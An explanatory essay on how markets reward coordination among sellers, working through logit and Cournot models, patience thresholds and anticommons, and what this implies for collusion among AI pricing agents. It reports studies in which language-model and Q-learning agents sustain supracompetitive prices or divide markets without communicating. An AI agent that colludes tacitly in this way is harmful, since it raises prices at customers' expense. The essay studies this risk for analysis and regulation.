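# How markets reward coordination and penalise fragmentation, and what this means for collusion among AI agents

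## Coordination, fragmentation and collusion in a simple market

Sellers of similar products can set prices separately, each for its own profit, or they can keep prices high together. They usually earn more together, but at their customers' expense, so competition law in most countries forbids them to agree on prices. Such arrangements also tend to break down, because a seller that charges slightly less than the others takes their customers and earns even more, at least for a while. Economists have studied the gain from coordinating and the incentive to undercut for well over a century, mostly in markets with few sellers (oligopolies) and mostly assuming that people make the decisions.

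Software now makes many pricing decisions. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had already automated their pricing in 2015, a count cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, infers that a substantial part of the competition on such platforms is between programs. Programs that can check every rival's price and respond at once might keep prices high more easily than people do, but they might also undercut each other faster.

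### The agents

The simplest pricing programs follow a fixed rule written by a person, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival, but never less than 12 dollars". In a 2017 speech, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, described how two such rules interacted when two companies sold the same textbook. One company's program roughly matched the rival's price, while the rival's program always charged 27% more than the first. Each program raised its price in response to the other until someone noticed. By then, the book was listed at 23 million dollars a copy and was not selling.

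Other programs arrive at a rule of their own by trial and error. The kind that economists have studied most is Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues gave each of their Q-learning agents 15 possible prices and a memory of one round. The agent keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet (with two sellers, 15 × 15 = 225 combinations of last round's prices) and a column for every price it can charge, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every round the agent revises one cell:

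new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (this round's profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on next round's profit relative to this round's. The agent usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random price to gather information, and does so less often as the rounds go by. Nobody gives it the demand formula or tells it to collude. Learning is slow because the agent updates one cell at a time. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, a pair of agents needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down.

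A language-model agent needs no such training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave a large language model a page of text in every round. The page contained an instruction to put the user's long-run profit first, the cost of making one unit, a price ceiling, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The model returned its reasoning, some notes for the next round and a price. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent could draw on earlier rounds only through its notes and the record. The instructions did not mention retaliation or price wars, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have already adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu,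 Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

Firms use algorithms not only to set prices but also to bid in auctions and trade securities. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that search for products, buy on a person's behalf and bargain, possibly with one another.

### What the terms mean

Coordination means that separate market participants make choices that fit together, whether they agreed on them, responded to each other or run the same software. It need not be harmful. When two railways time their trains so that passengers can change between them, the passengers benefit. Fragmentation is the opposite, where participants who could decide jointly decide separately, and each ignores how its choice affects the others' profits.

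Collusion is coordination among rivals that raises their profits at the expense of the other side of the market. The other side is usually the customers, but bidders can also collude against a seller by jointly holding down their bids. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) list distinguishing beneficial cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem for AI agents, because the line between them depends on the setting.

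Explicit collusion relies on communication or agreement. Idowu and colleagues give the example of two Sydney waste firms, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, which agreed to charge more for building and demolition waste. The Federal Court of Australia fined Bingo AU$30 million and Aussie Skips AU$3.5 million. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a few sellers to coordinate on higher prices or profits, in a way that harms consumers, without an agreement. Each seller watches what the others charge and responds. Byrne and de Roos studied petrol prices in Perth from 2001 to 2015. They found that BP became the price leader, the chains' price jumps became synchronised, and margins began to grow in 2010.

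Courts generally look for an agreement, which makes tacit collusion by software legally awkward. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that collusion by programs that choose their own pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the United States statute against agreements in restraint of trade. He then proposes a way to make such collusion unlawful.

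Researchers also disagree about when high prices count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues follow Harrington in requiring a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives sellers a reason to keep prices up. Fish and colleagues use a much broader definition, under which learning programs collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without a human having designed them to do so. Harrington also co-wrote this broader definition, which he and three colleagues proposed in 2024 because they thought it was too early for a precise one. A program that charges a high price only because it never found out that a lower one earns more would be colluding under the broad definition but not the narrow one. Much of the argument about AI agents depends on which definition the experimental results meet.

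### Competing on price and competing on quantity

In price (Bertrand) competition, sellers set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. If two sellers offer identical goods, each can take the whole market by charging a penny less than the other, so the price falls to cost. Differences between the products weaken this pressure, because some customers will pay a little more for the one they prefer.

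In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. Suppose the price is 13 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 1 to make. If two sellers make 3 units each, the price is 7 and each earns a profit of 18. But if one seller makes 3, the other earns the most by making 4.5. The price then falls to 5.5, and the seller making 4.5 units earns 20.25 while its rival earns 13.5. When each seller chooses its best quantity given the other's, both make 4 units, the price is 5 and each earns 16.

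Firms that sell several products can also collude by dividing the products between them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by language models could each make one of two goods more cheaply than the other. Each firm withdrew from the good that the other made more cheaply, even though they could not talk to each other.

### A market with four sellers

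Calvano and colleagues built a small price-competition market for their Q-learning agents. Fish and colleagues put language models into the same market, with two sellers, and Lee enlarged it to four. Every seller has one product, and all of them set prices at the same moment in each round. If the number of potential customers is 1, the share that buys from seller i is

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + … + exp((a − p₄)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

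and the seller's profit is (pᵢ − c) × qᵢ. Economists call this logit demand. The quality of each product, a, is 2, and the cost of a unit, c, is 1. The number μ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes; at 0.25, most customers will switch for a modest saving. The last term stands for customers who buy nothing, and with a₀ = 0 it equals 1.

If all four sellers charge 1.33, each product contributes about 14.5 to the sum, which comes to about 59. Each seller serves just under a quarter of the customers, and fewer than 2% buy nothing. Each seller's profit is 0.33 × 0.246, or about 0.08. The competitive price is 1.33 because no seller gains by changing only its own price in a single round (the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game).

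The joint-monopoly price, which maximises the four sellers' combined profit, is much higher, at 2.05. At this price, each seller serves 19% of the customers and earns a profit of 0.20, while 24% of customers buy nothing. Lee puts the customers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, at 1.02 under the competitive price and 0.36 under the monopoly price. Customers therefore lose 0.66 and the four sellers together gain 0.48, a net loss of 0.18.

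A little calculus on the demand formula shows where the gap between 1.33 and 2.05 comes from. A seller deciding alone does best when

p − c = μ ÷ (1 − its own share)

whereas four sellers deciding as one do best when

p − c = μ ÷ (share of customers who buy nothing)

A joint decision-maker counts customers as lost only if they leave the market, while a separate seller also counts those who switch to its rivals. At a price of 1.33, about 98 of every 100 customers a seller would lose by charging slightly more would go to its rivals. This share measures fragmentation in this market, because each seller ignores the profit those customers bring to the others.

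Each seller has an incentive to undercut a shared price of 2.05. If one drops to 1.50 while the other three stay put, it captures 68% of all customers and its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Each rival's profit falls to 0.08, about what it would have earned under full competition. (A cut to 1.60 would be slightly more profitable, but 1.50 is Lee's example.) A seller also loses by raising its price alone. If it goes to 2.05 while its rivals remain at 1.33, it keeps under 2% of the customers and earns about 0.02.

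With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47, which gives each seller a profit of about 0.22. The joint-monopoly price is about 1.93, which gives each about 0.34. Two sellers have less to gain from coordination than four because they already earn a fair amount without it. Coordinating raises their profits by roughly half, whereas four sellers would earn roughly two and a half times as much.

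### Measuring collusion

To compare markets, researchers need a scale that does not depend on the units. The usual one is the collusion index, which Calvano and colleagues call the average profit gain:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 when they earn what a monopolist would. If all four sellers charge 1.70, each earns 0.163, and the index is (0.163 − 0.082) ÷ (0.201 − 0.082) = 0.68. That price is about halfway between the competitive price of 1.33 and the monopoly price of 2.05. Profit rises steeply at first and flattens near the monopoly price, so sellers can collect most of the gain at prices well below it.

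Above 2.05, further price increases drive away so many customers that profit falls. Four sellers who all charge 2.71 earn 0.08 each, the same as at 1.33, and the index is 0 at both prices even though one is about twice the other.

| Prices of the four sellers | Customers who buy nothing | Profit each | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1.33 | 2% | 0.08 | 0 |
| All at 1.70 | 7% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
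| All at 2.05 | 24% | 0.20 | 1 |
| One at 1.50, three at 2.05 | 9% | 0.34 and 0.08 | 0.53 |
| All at 2.71 | 81% | 0.08 | 0 |
| All at 3.00 | 93% | 0.03 | −0.40 |

Language-model agents do set prices so high that they earn less than the competitive profit. Lee ran 20 markets in which GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, set all four prices. The average price was 2.62 and the average profit index was −0.15. Because a negative profit index can be mistaken for fierce competition, Lee also reports a price index, which uses the same formula with prices in place of profits. It was 1.78 for these markets, far above the monopoly level of 1. In 4 of 20 markets run entirely on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit.

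### Four views of high prices

The arithmetic of the four-seller market supports more than one account of what AI agents will do, each of which can be right about some markets.

Many economists hold that markets reward coordination. A seller that cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 gains 0.14 in that round. If its rivals respond by cutting to 1.33 permanently, it earns 0.12 less in every later round than if it had stayed at 2.05. A seller therefore keeps its price at 2.05 if it puts enough weight on the future, and the minimum weight needed is its patience threshold. An agent instructed to maximise long-run profit has the same incentive.

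More sceptical researchers expect coordination in the same market to break down. The 0.34 comes immediately, while the punishment comes later and only if rivals notice the undercutting and accept low profits themselves. The incentive to undercut is also stronger when there are more sellers. With two sellers at the monopoly price, the best undercut raises a seller's profit by about a fifth for one round; with four sellers, it raises it by about three quarters.

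Others doubt that the high prices in the experiments reflect strategy. Hadfield and Koh summarise work by Abada and Lambin which suggests that learning programs arrive at high prices because they explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more brings prices down towards the competitive level. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found that Q-learning agents in a Cournot market restricted their output, and restricted it even more when they had no memory or no concern for the future. Agents without memory cannot punish anyone, so Calvano and colleagues suspect that these agents had failed to learn. If failure to learn explains high prices in general, programs that learn better should compete harder.

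The remaining view attributes high prices to shared software. Rivals that rent the same model, or buy from the same vendor, may charge similar high prices because the same decision rule sets them all. Lee points out that tacit collusion requires sellers to settle on a common price and predict each other's responses, and that both are easier when the sellers share a decision rule. By that reasoning, sellers that use models from different companies should collude less. Lee designed the four-seller experiment to test this prediction.

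## The case that markets reward sellers for acting together

The view that markets reward coordination starts from the profit that sellers give up by deciding separately. Take the Cournot market in which the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make. A monopolist would make 6 units, charge 7 and earn 36. If there are n separate sellers, each makes 12 ÷ (n + 1) units, and together they earn

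4n ÷ (n + 1)²

of the monopoly profit. Two sellers therefore keep 89% of it, five keep 56% and ten keep 33%. (These fractions hold for any straight-line demand curve and any constant unit cost.) A seller that makes one more unit lowers the price of every unit on the market, but it counts only the loss on its own units. With ten equal sellers, nine tenths of that loss falls on the others.

Sellers lose more when they compete on price. In the logit market, two separate sellers earn 66% of the joint-monopoly profit and four earn 41%. If their goods are identical, they earn nothing above cost. The gain from coordination is therefore largest where there are many sellers. But this is a gain to the group, and any one seller would earn even more by undercutting the others while they kept their prices high. The case for lasting coordination therefore depends on the sellers competing with each other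 repeatedly.

### How patient the sellers must be

Suppose that rivals respond to any undercutting by charging the competitive price from the next round on, permanently. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, analysed a threat of this kind. Let C be a seller's profit per round while everyone holds the high price, D its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and N its competitive profit afterwards. A seller that never undercuts earns C in every round. With a discount factor of δ, that is worth

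C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)

today. A seller that undercuts earns D once and N ever after, which is worth D + δN ÷ (1 − δ). Holding the high price is worth at least as much if

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

The right-hand side is the patience threshold. It rises when undercutting brings in more, and falls when the return to competition hurts more.

In the four-seller logit market, the most profitable undercut lowers the price from 2.05 to about 1.605. This gives D = 0.355, compared with C = 0.201 and N = 0.081, so the threshold is 0.154 ÷ 0.274, or 0.56. With two sellers, the most profitable undercut lowers the price from 1.93 to 1.66, and the threshold is 0.39. Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n sellers of identical goods, because an undercutter takes the whole market's profit for one round and earns nothing afterwards, while a seller that holds the price earns 1/n of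 that profit each round.

| Sellers | Share of monopoly profit earned separately, Cournot | The same share, logit | Patience threshold, logit | Patience threshold, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 66% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 48% | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 64% | 41% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 56% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 33% | 28% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

These thresholds are low compared with the patience of an ordinary firm. A firm that discounts profits by 5% a year and changes its prices daily has a discount factor of 1.05 to the power −1/365, or about 0.9999. Even a 1% chance each day that the product disappears from the market would lower that only to about 0.99. Ivaldi and colleagues also show that if an undercutter can profit for T rounds before anyone can respond, the threshold becomes the T-th root of the original. By that formula, the four logit sellers could hold the monopoly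 price even if every price cut went unanswered for eleven years. This is not a forecast, but it suggests that patience is rarely the obstacle to collusion for firms that reprice daily.

The punishment can also be temporary. In the four-seller market, an undercutter gains 0.15 in a day and loses 0.12 for each day of competitive pricing that follows, so two days of punishment are enough to deter undercutting.

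Customers can raise the threshold by buying less often. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the United States government's bulk purchases of vaccines. A bidder that undercuts then gains more from each contract it wins, and its rivals must wait longer to retaliate.

A pricing program, however, may not weigh future profits as its owner does. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, say that researchers have no clear understanding of how language models discount future profits, and that the prompt may matter as much as the model. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested prompts that told agents to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon. The agents were built on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, and set prices against each other in pairs. Two patient agents charged about 22% more than the competitive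 price, and two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one ended up about 10% above it. Theory predicts this ordering but not the 10%, because a seller maximising only today's profit should undercut any price above the competitive one.

### Detecting a price cut

A threat to punish undercutting is useless if rivals cannot tell that anyone has undercut. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied sellers in this position. Each seller chooses a quantity and then sees the market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random, unobserved changes in demand. A low price may mean that a rival produced too much, or only that demand was low.

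The sellers in the model settle on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each makes its share of the monopoly output. When the price falls below it, they all start a price war, making Cournot quantities for a fixed number of rounds before returning to their monopoly shares. A seller that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from making slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war, so no seller overproduces.

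As a result, price wars break out even though no seller has cheated and they all know it. The sellers have to fight them anyway, because if they let a low price pass, each would have a reason to overproduce next time. Green and Porter give the example of an industry whose trade association publishes prices weekly. If the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each war lasts ten weeks, there is about one war a year. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. In this model the wars hold the cartel together, whereas many economists had read recurring price wars as a sign that a cartel was failing and that regulators could leave the industry alone.

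Poor information reduces the sellers' profits, though. Ivaldi and colleagues present a simpler version with two sellers of identical goods, in which demand sometimes vanishes for a round and a seller with no sales cannot tell whether its rival undercut it. Suppose both sellers are very patient. If demand vanishes in one round out of ten, a two-round price war is long enough to deter cheating, and the sellers keep 83% of what they would earn if they could see each other's prices. If it vanishes in four rounds out of ten, the price war has to last six rounds and they keep only 29%. If it vanishes in half the rounds or more, no price war is long enough to deter cheating.

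Software could make the most difference here. A program that reads every rival's posted price doesn't have to infer what rivals are charging, and it can respond the same day. It has no such advantage where sellers negotiate contracts privately or send discount codes to individual customers. Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of agents in which one had less access to its rival's past prices than the other. Prices in these pairs were about 7% above the competitive level, compared with 22% when both agents had the same data.

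Rivals must also be willing to carry out the punishment. In the four-seller market, a return to 1.33 costs the punishers just as much per round as it costs the undercutter. Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that sellers who can talk after a defection may agree to skip a punishment that hurts them all. A seller who expects this has less reason not to undercut, so in many games the sellers can sustain less cooperation. Programs that interact only through prices have less opportunity to renegotiate, which is one way the lack of communication might help them cooperate.

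### Meeting in several markets

Large firms often face the same rivals in many places, and they can link their threats across markets. Suppose two sellers of identical goods meet in two cities, each worth 100 a round at the monopoly price. The first seller has 70% of the northern city and 30% of the southern one, and the second has the reverse. In the north alone, the second seller earns 30 a round if it keeps the monopoly price and 100 once if it undercuts, so its patience threshold is 0.70. Suppose instead that undercutting in either city starts a price war in both. A seller that undercuts in one city might as well undercut in both, which earns it 200 once. Keeping the monopoly price earns it 100 a round across the two cities, so the threshold drops to 0.50.

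The improvement comes from the unequal shares. If each seller had half of each city, the threshold would be 0.50 with or without the link. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out the general conditions under which meeting in several markets makes collusion easier in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*. Since firms that reprice daily are already more than patient enough to collude, the practical benefit of linked threats may be that they make up for slow or unreliable detection.

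Airlines offer a good test of whether meeting in many markets helps firms coordinate, because two carriers may overlap on a handful of routes or on hundreds. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* estimates how far each carrier takes account of its rivals' profits when it sets fares. Carriers with little overlap did not cooperate, while those that met on many routes coordinated almost perfectly. Additional overlap affected coordination only between carriers that started with little or moderate overlap. The estimates depend on a model of how airlines compete, and carriers choose their routes, so part of the apparent effect of overlap may have another cause.

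Rivals can also coordinate by staying out of each other's markets. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) analyses this as a separate form of collusion. Breaches are easy for rivals to notice, because a new competitor is more conspicuous than a small discount. The language-model firms of Lin and colleagues behaved this way, and no firm returned to a market it had left. With unit costs of 40 in its own market and 50 in its rival's, a firm that has its own market to itself earns 1,800 a round. It could earn another 200 by re-entering its rival's market, but if both firms then competed in both markets, each would earn about 1,444. The patience threshold is 0.36, so two reasonably patient firms would stay out. Lin and colleagues take the agents' restraint as a sign that they foresaw retaliation, but agents that never considered re-entering would have behaved the same way.

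### Settling on a price

At a discount factor of 0.9999, the four logit sellers have too many workable arrangements to choose from. Any common price from 1.34 to 2.70 earns each of them more than competition does, and the threat of returning to 1.33 is enough to sustain it. In whole cents, that makes 137 possible prices, several dozen of them above the monopoly price. There are many more arrangements in which the four charge different prices or take turns, and charging 1.33 forever is also an equilibrium.

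The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the basic result before anyone published it, describes this abundance. If players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any division of profits that leaves each player better off than the punishment would. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version with discounting in 1986. The theorem shows what sellers could sustain, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach. Both high and low prices among AI agents are consistent with the theorem, so experiments and field data have to settle the disagreement about these agents.

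The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes that this choice among many high prices is a common reason for thinking that tacit collusion is difficult without communication. Green and Porter shared this view and assumed that their sellers had made an explicit agreement, because a trigger price and a price war of fixed length seemed too elaborate for firms to arrive at separately.

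Settling on a price and enforcing it are largely separate problems. If the goods are standard and every firm uses the same technology, the monopoly price may be easy to work out even if firms can't observe each other's output. If the products differ, firms may see everything their rivals do and still not know what counts as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues, for example, ask whether a Christmas promotion or an improvement in quality breaks a tacit understanding. Human sellers sometimes solve this problem by following a leader, as the petrol chains in Perth followed BP. Programs might do the same, or they might arrive at similar prices because they work in similar ways.

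### How one seller's increase spreads

Prices can also rise without any punishment. When a rival charges more, some of its customers become available, and a seller usually does best to raise its own price a little as well. Economists therefore call prices strategic complements. Quantities in Cournot competition are usually strategic substitutes, meaning that when one seller makes less, the other does best to make more.

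Suppose that each of two sellers does best to raise its price by 0.4 for every 1 that its rival adds. (At the competitive price of the two-seller logit market, the figure is 0.42.) Now suppose that both sellers install software that charges 0.10 more than the best reply. Each responds to the other's increase as well as adding its own 0.10, so

increase = 0.10 + 0.4 × increase

and both prices go up by 0.167. If only one seller has the biased software, its price goes up by 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.4²), or 0.119, and its rival's goes up by 0.4 times that, or 0.048.

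In the Cournot market, a seller produces half a unit more for every unit that its rival cuts. If biased software leads both sellers to produce 0.10 less than their best reply, each produces only 0.067 less than it would without the bias, because each partly offsets the other's cut.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1985, showed that competitors' responses to a firm's aggressive move can help or hurt that firm, depending on whether the firms compete with strategic complements or substitutes. It found that with strategic complements, firms deliberately underinvest in fixed costs, because a firm with an expensive plant and low unit costs would be tempted to cut its price, and its rivals would cut theirs in response.

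By the same reasoning, a seller has a selfish motive to use software that prices slightly too high. In the two-seller logit market, if one seller's program raises its price by 0.119 and the rival responds with its most profitable price, the first seller's profit rises from 0.223 to about 0.236. The rival earns even more, about 0.274, because it gains customers while also charging a higher price. Neither seller has threatened the other. For this to work, the rival's program must respond to the increase and the first seller must leave its own program unchanged. Fast repricing can serve as this kind of commitment. The effect might also explain the mixed pairs of Keppo and colleagues, since a short-sighted agent's best reply to a rival's high price is itself above the competitive price.

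Amplification can raise prices only so far. To hold the joint-monopoly price of 1.93, each program would have to charge 0.26 more than its best reply. Without punishment, nothing would then stop either seller from removing its bias to raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41. Amplification is also weaker with more sellers. In the four-seller market, a seller raises its price by only 0.24 when all three rivals raise theirs by 1, so a bias of 0.10 in all four programs raises prices by about 0.13. A program that prices slightly too low also leads its rivals to lower their prices, so we can infer little about AI agents from amplification until we know whether they tend to price too high or too low.

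High prices of this kind can count as collusion under the broad definition that Fish and colleagues use, but not under the narrow one, because nobody is punished.

### Which software firms keep

A firm can end up with software that coordinates without understanding any of this, just by trying different programs and keeping the one that earns the most. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that firms have strong incentives to adopt whatever raises their profits, even at their customers' expense, and that those that abstain may fall behind. It also argues that competition between AI vendors would not help, because they would compete to offer agents that find collusive prices sooner.

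Whether trial and error favours coordination depends on how quickly rivals respond. Suppose all four logit sellers charge 2.05 and one of them tests an undercutting program for 30 days. If its rivals cut their prices to 1.33 the next day and keep them there, the program earns an average of 0.09 a day, less than half of the 0.20 that the old one earned, and the firm drops it. If the rivals take more than 13 days to respond, the undercutting program earns more than the old one over the trial. This is the same comparison as the patience threshold, with the length of the trial in place of the discount factor. A firm that judges its software by the first week's sales will tend to keep programs that undercut, even if its shareholders are patient.

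The argument is weaker when firms start out competing. A firm that tests a price of 2.05 while its three rivals charge 1.33 earns 0.02 instead of 0.08, so it will not repeat the test. Trial and error by single firms can sustain coordination, or raise prices in small steps where rivals follow, but it cannot easily produce a jump from competitive prices to coordinated ones. The outcome also depends on what firms compare, because a firm that copies its most profitable rival instead of looking at its own results may well copy an undercutter.

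### The argument from computing power

The preprint *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* (Maymin, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for software, that markets are competitive only because collusion is too hard to compute. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

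According to Maymin, colluding sellers have to find the best joint prices, distinguish cheating from swings in demand, and devise a punishment. Each of these tasks is NP-hard, or at least as hard as any problem in NP. A competing seller only has to find its own best reply, which is easy to compute. If P equalled NP, sellers could do all three tasks. If it does not, they cannot detect cheating in complicated markets, the threat of punishment is empty, and prices fall to the competitive level. As AI increases what firms can compute, Maymin expects markets to move from competition, through a period of on-and-off price wars, to stable collusion.

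The argument requires cheating to be hard to detect, but its assumptions don't make it hard enough. Maymin assumes that all firms see all prices after every round. In the case used to prove that detection is hard, the sellers have agreed to charge one fixed price regardless of demand, so they can see immediately when a firm cheats on its price, without computing anything. A later step relies on agreed prices that change with the state of demand, but Maymin also assumes that no firm observes that state, so it is unclear how the firms could follow the agreement.

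The paper's own extensions also weaken the main result. To get from P ≠ NP to competition, Maymin must also assume that detecting cheating is hard in the particular market. Maymin argues that this is true of nearly all markets but does not fully account for the exceptions. In one proposition, patient firms can collude partially with an imperfect test for cheating, if the test is right more than half the time. A test that is right 80% of the time would let them sustain at least 80% of the full collusive profit. Maymin also concedes that in simple markets a rule such as matching the industry leader's price might keep prices up without hard computation. The worked example also contains a mistake. It gives a competitive price of about 5 and a collusive price of about 7 when demand is high, but its demand formula implies 7.33 and 10.5, so the supposedly collusive price is lower than the true competitive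 one.

Better AI will not change whether P equals NP, which is a fixed mathematical fact, but it can let firms solve larger problems, at least approximately. This plausibly makes cheating easier to spot in markets with thousands of products and unstable demand. However, that already follows from Green and Porter, whose sellers would fight fewer price wars if they could read the market more accurately. Maymin does draw testable predictions from the theory. One is that where firms price with AI, simple markets should have higher markups than complicated ones. Another is that rules forcing sellers to publish their prices in real time should make customers pay more.

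## The case that fragmentation is costly in itself

When rival sellers compete instead of coordinating, their customers gain more than the sellers lose. But in some markets, both buyers and sellers are worse off when sellers make decisions separately than when they coordinate.

### Goods that are useless apart

Suppose that buyers need two parts, such as a left shoe and a right shoe, and that neither is any use alone. Economists call such goods complements, and goods that can replace one another substitutes. The parts cost nothing to make, and if a pair costs P in total, buyers take a quantity of 1 − P. A single owner of both parts charges 1/2, sells 1/2 and earns 1/4. If the parts have separate owners, the most profitable price for each depends on what the other charges:

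p₁ = (1 − p₂) ÷ 2 and p₂ = (1 − p₁) ÷ 2

Both equations hold when each owner charges 1/3. A pair then costs 2/3, and buyers purchase only 1/3. The owners' combined profit falls from 0.25 to 2/9, or about 0.22, and the buyers' surplus falls from 0.125 to about 0.056.

The pair costs too much because each owner, when it raises its price, ignores the sales the other loses. If the two agree to charge 1/4 each, each is tempted to raise its price rather than cut it. An owner that charges 3/8 instead earns 0.141 rather than 0.125, while the other's profit falls to 0.094.

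Augustin Cournot worked this out in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which are combined to make brass. The same book contains his analysis of quantity competition, and the two problems are closely related. When n separate owners each sell a necessary part, their combined profit is n ÷ (n + 1)², which is what n Cournot rivals would earn with the same demand and no costs, but the effect on buyers is different.

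| Separate sellers | Combined profit in either case | Price, rivals | Buyers' surplus, rivals | Total price, necessary parts | Buyers' surplus, necessary parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.004 |

Owners of necessary parts who meet repeatedly can hold the price down in the same way that rivals hold it up. If each threatens to go back to charging 1/3, a discount factor of 0.53 is enough to keep both at 1/4. Pricing agents that learned to retaliate would therefore make buyers of these parts better off.

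*The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) describes a similar problem in property law. In an anticommons, many people can keep others from using a resource, so nobody can use it without the others' agreement and it lies idle. This is the reverse of a commons, such as a fishery, which people overuse because nobody can keep the others out. Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where storefronts stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods.

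Buchanan and Yoon (2000) worked out the mathematics in *Symmetric Tragedies*. They imagine a car park where drivers need a green permit from one person and a red permit from another. A single owner would admit half the cars that would come if parking were free. Two permit sellers would admit a third of them, and as the number of sellers grows, the share falls towards zero. They also describe an investor in Sardinia whose plan for a seaside and hunting resort needed permits from several regional agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife agency. They concede that officials may not be trying to maximise fees, so the car park model fits this case less closely.

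The Moscow evidence is open to doubt. Sawers (2010) argues in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that kiosks were common because credit was scarce and they needed less capital, and because taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged larger shops. This weakens Heller's example but not the arithmetic of complements.

Single ownership is not always the best remedy, either. In the car park, keeping some cars out is useful because it prevents congestion. Knowledge does not get congested, and *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls it misleading to present single ownership as the social optimum there. In the two-part example, a single owner charges 1/2 for something that costs nothing to supply, which excludes half the people who could have used it. That is better than two owners charging a total of 2/3, but still far from ideal.

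### Bargaining over one deal

Shoe sellers post prices to many buyers and lose some of them by charging too much. When sellers instead negotiate a single deal, they may all agree to it whether or not they have united. In that case, unity affects only how they divide the gains. A common way to estimate the division is the Shapley value. If the parties arrive one at a time, a party's Shapley value is the value its arrival adds, averaged over all possible orders.

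Suppose a buyer values a deal at 1 and needs only one of two interchangeable sellers. Each party's share is the value it adds on arrival, averaged over the six orders in which the three can arrive. A given seller adds 1 only if it arrives second, after the buyer, which happens in one order out of six. Each seller therefore gets 1/6, and together they get 1/3. If they merge, the merged seller adds 1 whenever it arrives after the buyer, which happens in one of the two possible orders, so it gets 1/2.

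Now suppose the buyer needs both sellers. The deal is worth nothing until all three parties have arrived, so each gets 1/3 and the sellers together get 2/3. If they merge, they get only 1/2, because they have given up one of their two vetoes.

| | Sellers' share when separate | Sellers' share when joined |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer needs either seller | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The buyer needs both sellers | 2/3 | 1/2 |

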